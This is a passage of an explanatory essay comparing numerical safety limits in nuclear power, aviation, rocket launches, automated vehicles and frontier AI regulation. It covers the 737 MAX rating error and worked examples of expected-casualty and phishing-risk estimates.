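Travers explains that the policy statement shaped decisions about which improvements to require at existing plants but was not a regulation. Operators do not have to prove that they meet its goals. In 1990, the commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", so the goals can also be a reason to stop requiring improvements.

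*Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) traces how Three Mile Island influenced the NRC's use of probabilistic risk assessment up to its 1995 policy, which encouraged such calculations as a complement to the older engineering rules. Under later guidance, the NRC treats a change to a plant as very small if it raises the core-damage rate by less than 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and normally refuses an increase above 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant must also keep its safety margins and several independent layers of protection. Engineers call this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because a low risk estimate cannot make up for a missing layer of protection.

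The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the calculations were too inconsistent even for this role. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee have the same design and owner, yet Watts Bar at first appeared about 13 times more likely to have an accident. Recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two, which real differences between the sites could explain, but most of the original gap must have come from the analysis.

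The American rules are also changing. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the rules that the commission is rewriting under a presidential order of May 2025, which gave it 18 months to finish. One 2026 proposal would let operators use quantitative results to show that a change to a plant causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency. This would give the numbers more weight in routine decisions.

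### Britain's limits and its caution about software

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its risk limits in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and revised them in 1992. It considered an annual risk of death intolerable if it was above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public. It called an annual risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

British law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These limits are not in the law, but they help inspectors apply that duty. A plant that meets the 1 in 10,000 limit must still make any improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

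Suppose 1,000 neighbours each face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a new valve would halve it. The valve would save one life every 200 years on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £10,000 a year. A British operator could not refuse the valve just because it cost £12,000 a year, but could refuse if it cost £1 million. The British duty to reduce risk continues below the limit, whereas the American goals can justify making no further reductions once a number is met.

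Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also advises that engineers should generally not claim that failures with a common cause are rarer than 1 in 100,000 demands. It regards this as the best figure that data and analysis can support, even for a simple system. An operator with two identical protection channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands therefore can't normally multiply the two rates and claim one failure in a million demands.

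For software, Britain's nuclear regulator expects evidence that the developers followed good practice and an independent examination of the finished program. The Sizewell B nuclear plant has one protection system that runs on software and a second that uses none, so a programming error cannot disable both. If the plant had relied on the software alone, the argument over whether it failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands would have mattered much more.

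### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation. Its binding rule for large aircraft says that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. The numbers appear in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance without the force of law, and manufacturers may propose other ways to comply.

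| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, discomfort or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries among passengers | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limits are approximate. For a catastrophic failure, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times higher, because data on components are rarely precise.

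The one in a billion comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that 10% of them resulted from problems with the aircraft's systems. They concluded that such problems should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every danger together proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

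1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA has kept the value in its guidance since 1982 on the grounds that aircraft designed to meet it have been acceptably safe. Nobody derived it from what passengers would accept or what testing could show.

The larger the fleet, the more likely a failure at the limit is to happen at least once. Suppose 5,000 copies of an airliner each fly for 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of happening at least once in those hours, although the FAA describes "extremely improbable" as not expected in the life of the whole fleet. If all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have 30 catastrophic accidents. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and most failures should be well below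 the limit.

Testing a complete system to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours would take billions of hours, so manufacturers calculate the figure from its parts. If a backup has a hidden fault 0.1% of the time, and the main system fails once in a million hours, both are out of action together about once in a billion hours. The 0.1% and the one in a million are both large enough for engineers to measure. Multiplying them is valid only if the faults are independent, an assumption that did not hold in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs.

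The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Manufacturers must also look for fires, leaks and maintenance mistakes that could disable a system and its backup together, even if each part has a low estimated probability of failure.

### Why software gets no failure probability

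Engineers can measure how often pumps fail because pumps wear out at different times, but software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes. The FAA says exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, so manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a disciplined process for preventing and finding errors.

The worse the effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous the development process must be. The industry standard, DO-178, defines five levels of rigor. At the highest level, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must trace every requirement to the code and back, and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Software whose failure would have only minor effects has to meet far fewer objectives.

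The process for the highest level does not yield a failure rate, and nobody has shown that software developed to that level fails as rarely as one in a billion. The one-in-a-billion figure in a safety assessment therefore mainly covers parts that break at random, and it leaves out the chance that the developers misunderstood what the software should do. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, that chance may be much larger than the calculated risk.

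The FAA treats pilots in a similar way. It does not consider calculating the probability of a crew error feasible. A manufacturer can assume that the pilots will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the response does not overload them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

That assumption failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

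In October 2018, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the crew lost control. The same happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the unwanted movement, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off.

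The rating mattered because a major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and a single fault is allowed to cause it. In a fleet of 350 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at the limit for "major" would occur about ten times a year. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor, however reliable it was. With the lower rating, Boeing could have calculated the sensor's failure rate correctly and still approved a dangerous design.

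After the first crash, the FAA also estimated that without a correction the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The estimate correctly indicated a serious danger, but it averaged the risk over decades and so was a poor guide to the next few months.

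Congress responded in 2020 with a law that led the FAA to ask for clearer documentation of failures and of how quickly pilots respond. Manufacturers that rely on the crew should now consult pilots and human-factors specialists about whether people will notice a warning and act in time. Some situations may also need simulator tests. The guidance still gives no probability for pilot error. That seems reasonable, because a realistic simulator test, unlike a made-up number, might have exposed Boeing's mistake.

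### Expected casualties per rocket launch

Rocket launches have the most direct legal limit. The US federal regulation *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* allows a launch only if the risk to the public is low enough. Its main criterion limits the expected number of casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, to 0.0001 per launch. A separate criterion limits each individual's risk of becoming a casualty to one in a million.

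An expected number combines probability with harm:

expected casualties = P(failure) × average casualties if it fails.

If a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a failure would injure or kill 0.01 people on average, the expected number of casualties is 1 per 10,000 launches. Analysts calculate the average casualties per failure using the rocket's path, the likely debris, the weather and the number of people below.

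An earlier edition of the Code of Federal Regulations set separate limits of 30 in a million for individual hazards such as falling debris. In 2016, the FAA replaced these with one combined limit for debris, toxic gas and blast, and gave re-entry its own limit. The 2019 edition, which LegalFix reproduces, sets the combined limit for a launch at 100 in a million. A launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and no other risk would have exceeded the earlier debris limit but would meet the combined one.

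The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety argued for the same limit in 2014. It calculated that the yearly risk from launches would be a third of the risk that conventional aviation poses to people on the ground. But that comparison depends on the number of launches, which a per-launch limit does not restrict.

The hardest input to estimate is the failure probability of a new rocket. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the regulations require the analysis to account for the record of earlier vehicles that companies developed and launched in similar circumstances, so an operator can't rely on its engineers' estimate alone. If the engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100, but a third of comparable rockets failed on their first flights, using that record would raise the expected casualties 33-fold. The rule in effect sets the operator's starting prior, although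 somebody still has to decide which rockets are comparable.

An expected number can also hide a rare disaster, which is why Kaplan and Garrick rejected probability times consequence as a measure of risk. Launch operators therefore have to protect the public separately against events with severe consequences. One option in the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) is to keep the expected casualties *given* a failure below 0.001. The rocket above exceeds that limit, at 0.01, so its operator would need a way to end the flight safely or a strong record of reliability. The conditional limit is useful because engineers can check whether a rocket meets it without knowing how likely the rocket is to fail.

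### Pass marks, design targets and weak points

In each industry, regulators combine the number with a requirement that a low probability cannot override.

| Number | Legal force | Requirement alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor goals | Policy that guides the regulator | Several independent layers of protection |
| British risk limits | Guidance on a legal duty | Further reductions wherever reasonably practicable |
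| Aviation's one in a billion | Guidance on a binding rule | No single failure may be catastrophic |
| Casualties per launch | Binding limit | Protection against high-consequence failures |

Only the launch limit works as a real pass mark. It is far less extreme than aviation's limit, and much of the calculation depends on things people can check, such as where debris would fall and how many people live there. Rockets also fail often enough that their records can be used to correct a bad estimate. Even so, the FAA does not rely on the average alone.

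Aviation's number works better as a design target. An engineer who has to reach a failure probability of one in a billion cannot do it with one ordinary component, so must add a backup and show that the two fail independently. That improves the aircraft even if the calculated probability is wrong by a factor of 100. The good safety record of airliners supports the whole method, including the inspections and the correction of faults after accidents, but it doesn't show that any particular calculation was accurate. When the FAA cannot define the scenarios well enough to calculate a probability, as with cabin evacuation equipment, it requires specific design features instead.

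For reactors, the calculations have been most useful for finding weak points. The Reactor Safety Study found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and operators had dealt with it by 1978. The decision to address it did not depend on the exact total risk, because the valve problem would still be the largest contributor if every estimate were ten times too low.

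A ranking of dangers is more robust than a total only when errors affect its entries in similar ways. If analysts overlook earthquakes, or assume that pilots will always respond in time, a serious danger can rank last or be left out. A regulator can check for such mistakes by changing one assumption at a time and seeing whether the ranking changes. For MCAS, assuming that the pilots did not respond in time would have changed the failure's rating from "major" to "catastrophic".

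## How rules for learned systems treat such numbers

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, contain a number much like aviation's, but only as an "indicative" limit in a footnote. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle is free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services, but it chooses its own acceptance criteria, meaning the level of risk at which the vehicle counts as safe enough. The footnote's limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

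### One death in 10 million hours

This limit is 100 times less strict than aviation's one in a billion, but it covers all fatal accidents together, whereas aviation's applies to each kind of failure. The limit is stricter than the record of American drivers. At 25 miles per hour, Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles comes to 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours.

Measuring risk per hour favours slow vehicles. A shuttle that averages 10 miles per hour could cause one death per 100 million miles and still meet the limit, while a car that averages 50 miles per hour could cause no more than one per 500 million miles.

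Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driven 3,000 hours a year, would need almost seven years, and its software could not change during that time. The EU's small-series scheme has so far let manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opens the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly, and adds technical requirements for it.

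The cap limits total harm even if the estimated death rate is wrong. At the indicative limit, those 1,500 cars would cause about one death every two years, while a million cars driven as much would cause 300 a year. The cap also limits how many cars can share a fault before anyone notices it.

Alongside the indicative number, the EU rules include requirements that an inspector can test directly. For example, when another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

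v / (2a) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the closing speed and a is the strongest braking expected of the car, 6 metres per second squared. The car has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the formula gives 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A car either passes or fails this test, but the result doesn't indicate how often drivers will cut in with less time than the formula gives.

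### Estimating the risk that remains

Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes three ways a manufacturer could estimate the risk that remains after such tests. Manufacturers may combine these approaches or replace them with their own.

One approach is to simulate many versions of each traffic situation and weight the results by how often the situation occurs. Suppose a child runs out from behind a bus once in 100,000 hours of driving, the simulated car hits the child in 1 run out of 1,000, and one such collision in ten is fatal. This situation then adds one death per billion hours, or 1% of the indicative limit. If children actually run out ten times as often, it adds 10% of the limit. The simulation can't reveal an error in the frequency, because the frequency is an input.

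Engineers can also replay complete recordings of earlier test drives with the current software and estimate how many collisions it would have had. This partly solves the problem of restarting the count after every update. They can turn near misses in the recordings into new simulated situations.

The third approach uses only real driving, but splits a rare failure into more common ones. If the camera misses a pedestrian in 1 in 1,000 encounters and the radar in 1 in 10,000, and the misses are independent, both fail in 1 in 10 million. Engineers can check the two rates with about 33,000 encounters instead of 30 million. But if fog blinds both sensors in one encounter in a million, they fail together 11 times as often as calculated. JRC therefore requires some independence between the failures, and recommends combining any numerical estimate with qualitative arguments.

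### A competent and careful driver

The United Nations has taken a less numerical approach. In June 2026, its vehicle-regulation forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The regulation requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

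A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. For a driverless car, one claim might be that it stops for pedestrians at night, and the evidence might be simulations, track tests and road records. A related draft for worldwide use has no single "bright-line performance metric", according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also keep reporting on their vehicles after sale and fit equipment that records safety data.

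Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard and also requires self-driving vehicles to make the roads safer overall. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes judging a vehicle by its behaviour, such as how well it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to road conditions. People in the government's workshops also tended to describe careful driving by behaviour rather than statistics. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver: one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

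A careful driver is a more demanding standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose such people do 10% of the driving and cause half the deaths. If the average is one death in 10 million hours, the other drivers cause one in 18 million hours. A driverless car that only matched the average would be 1.8 times as deadly as the careful drivers it is supposed to equal. JRC similarly points out that the EU's indicative number comes from general accident data and doesn't reflect how well careful drivers perform.

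The British government considered setting a higher standard than careful and competent driving, partly because some people thought that standard too low for machines that never get tired. It decided against this, noting that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that stricter national rules could delay the safety benefits. But in the same consultation, it acknowledged that its earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either.

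I think judging behaviour is a sensible way to catch a bad driver, but weak evidence that a car rarely kills anyone. A human driving test can be short because examiners know a lot about how people will drive the next day if they drive well for an hour. They know much less about a neural network, which may handle a busy junction perfectly and then fail to recognise a person in an unusual coat. Even 1,000 randomly chosen situations without a mistake would show only, with 95% confidence, that the system makes no more than about 3 mistakes per 1,000 situations.

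Operating records can fill part of this gap. *Automated vehicles* cites research by Waymo, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The consultation treats this as evidence about one company's cars, compared with average drivers. The 2024 Act also requires the government to assess the whole self-driving fleet's performance every year.

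American regulators are at an earlier stage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration plans to seek public comment on how to assess automated vehicles. It expects to choose driving skills that it can test objectively and repeatedly, along with measures for tracking safety.

### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation already had a way to approve software without giving it a failure rate, and European regulators have tried to extend it to learned systems. In 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes "learning assurance", which adds checks on the training data, training process and trained model to the usual development process. The agency also asks for measurable bounds on a model's performance on unseen data. Such bounds are easier to obtain for moderate error rates than for aviation's one in a billion, which is impractical to show by testing. A designer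 can avoid having to show such a low rate for the learned component by putting a simpler, conventional monitor around it, if the monitor is reliable.

### Laws that specify the size of a catastrophe

Laws on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, have tended to specify the size of a disaster more precisely than its probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the definition gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. A court would therefore have to decide where the law begins to apply between a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 60 people.

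The size limit also applies to each incident separately, so ten incidents that each killed 20 people would all fall below it, despite causing 200 deaths in total. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, set its limit at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, again without defining that risk as a number.

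Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that the code lets them express a risk as a score such as "moderate", as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as ranges of probability and financial damage. They can therefore comply without giving a probability. One developer might call a 1% risk "unlikely" while another uses the same word for a 20% risk, and a regulator who saw only the words could not tell the difference.

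The code also requires a safety margin between the estimated risk and the level the developer considers acceptable. The margin has to allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra protection before release if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If better tools could raise the score by 15 percentage points after release, the developer should add that protection when the score reaches 35%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers often leave out such margins.

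### What developers have committed to

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies agreed to identify the point at which the risks from their models would be intolerable. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds in the frameworks that companies had published by January 2026. The thresholds they quote from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon describe what a model could do or how much it could help an attacker, and give no probability of harm.

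| Company | Cyberattack threshold, in summary |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "high" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically |
| Anthropic | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use |

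Google's threshold comes closest to a statement about risk, because "expected harm" combines probability with severity, but Google sets no figure for either. Meta based its thresholds on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. xAI relied on its model to refuse harmful requests and planned to add cyber thresholds later. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying a threshold.

Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Meta used its thresholds to decide when to stop development or withhold a model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs to decide when to apply increasingly strict safeguards. Two companies could therefore get the same result for the same capability and make different decisions.

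A capability threshold leaves out how many people will use the model and what they want to do with it. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, and the model would give each attacker a 1% chance of success. If the developer gives access to 1,000 typical users, the chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 100,000, and checking who the users are would lower it further. If the developer releases the same model to 100 million people, about 100 will try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

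### Building an estimate for phishing

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to translate capabilities into risks. An analyst draws the factors that lead to harm as points, adds arrows to show which factors affect which, and gives each factor a probability for every combination of the factors that affect it. They illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

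A simplified network shows how this works. Suppose attackers send a company 1,000 phishing emails a year, and a fifth of them are convincing. A filter stops 90% of all the emails. Staff click on 5% of the convincing ones that get through and 1% of the others. The expected number of clicks is

1,000 × 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 1.8 a year.

Now suppose AI makes 60% of the emails convincing.

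| Situation | Expected clicks a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 emails without AI | 1.8 |
| 1,000 emails written by AI | 3.4 |
| 10,000 emails written by AI | 34 |
| 10,000 emails written by AI, and the filter misses 20% of convincing ones | 64 |

In this example, the greater number of emails matters far more than their quality. A test of how persuasively a model writes would measure only the rise from 1.8 to 3.4. The last row adds an arrow from the quality of an email to the filter's chance of stopping it. This nearly doubles the answer, so an analyst who left out the arrow would get a precise figure from the wrong model.

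Analysts can also use a network to reason from effects to causes. If AI wrote half the emails and the filter treated all emails alike, an email that someone clicked on would have a 65% chance of being AI-written. Analysts can update the network with evidence from real incidents in the same way.

The network also shows which uncertainties matter most. If the share of convincing AI emails could be from 30% to 90%, 10,000 emails would produce between 22 and 46 clicks. If the share is fixed at 60% but attackers could send from 2 to 50 times as many emails as before, the range is 7 to 170 clicks. Better tests of the model would narrow only the first range, because narrowing the second requires information about attackers.

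Jackson and colleagues would take their inputs from benchmarks, other evaluations and "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers. They discuss how AI could both increase the volume of phishing and help defenders stop it, so a useful network has to include both effects. They present the method as a way to develop thresholds and don't propose a definitive threshold.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar modelling method by Murray and colleagues, which breaks an attack into steps, estimates how it would go without AI, and uses benchmark results as a proxy for how much AI would help. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. Such models may have to rely on expert judgement where no records exist.

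The inputs can also go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month of early 2025. By November 2025, investigators had found a state-sponsored group that used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. New data can correct a probability in the network, but when AI goes from helping attackers to running most of the attack, the network may need different factors and arrows.

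### The dispute over numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits object that a capability threshold hides how much risk a company has decided to accept. A company that releases a capable model has accepted some probability of disaster whether or not it writes the figure down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that safeguards are harder to justify when nobody has connected them to a specific harm. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain, so developers know when they are approaching one.

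Opponents reply that present estimates are too weak to support a limit. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 with a plausible range of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 can't show whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 500. Readers may forget that range once "1 in 1,000" appears in a table. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that scores can give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or decide where to spend money. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to express as a single quantity, and a risk may involve many interacting scenarios.

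At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together people from AI companies, civil society, the nuclear industry and aviation. According to the OECD, some participants pointed out that AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have a short record of incidents. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

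The nuclear comparison supports starting to calculate, but it is a poor argument for making the result binding. Rasmussen's team understated its uncertainty even though it had failure records for pumps and valves, and the NRC later used such calculations without making its safety goals binding on operators. AI developers could publish estimates, with their ranges and inputs, before any regulator requires a particular result. Outsiders could then challenge an assumption, such as the number of likely attackers, which they can't do when a company reports only that its model is below a capability threshold.

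Participants in Paris also warned against applying one standard of evidence to every danger, since cybercrime is well established while the risks from autonomous AI are newer. A forecast of 34 phishing clicks a year can be checked against what happens, and a regulator could tighten a limit that turned out to be too loose. No relevant historical data exist for checking a forecast of loss of control over AI, so a numerical limit on that risk would mostly govern which assumptions developers may make. According to the OECD's account, numbers can also hide how far thresholds depend on value judgements. Participants wanted governments, developers, researchers and the public to help set the thresholds.
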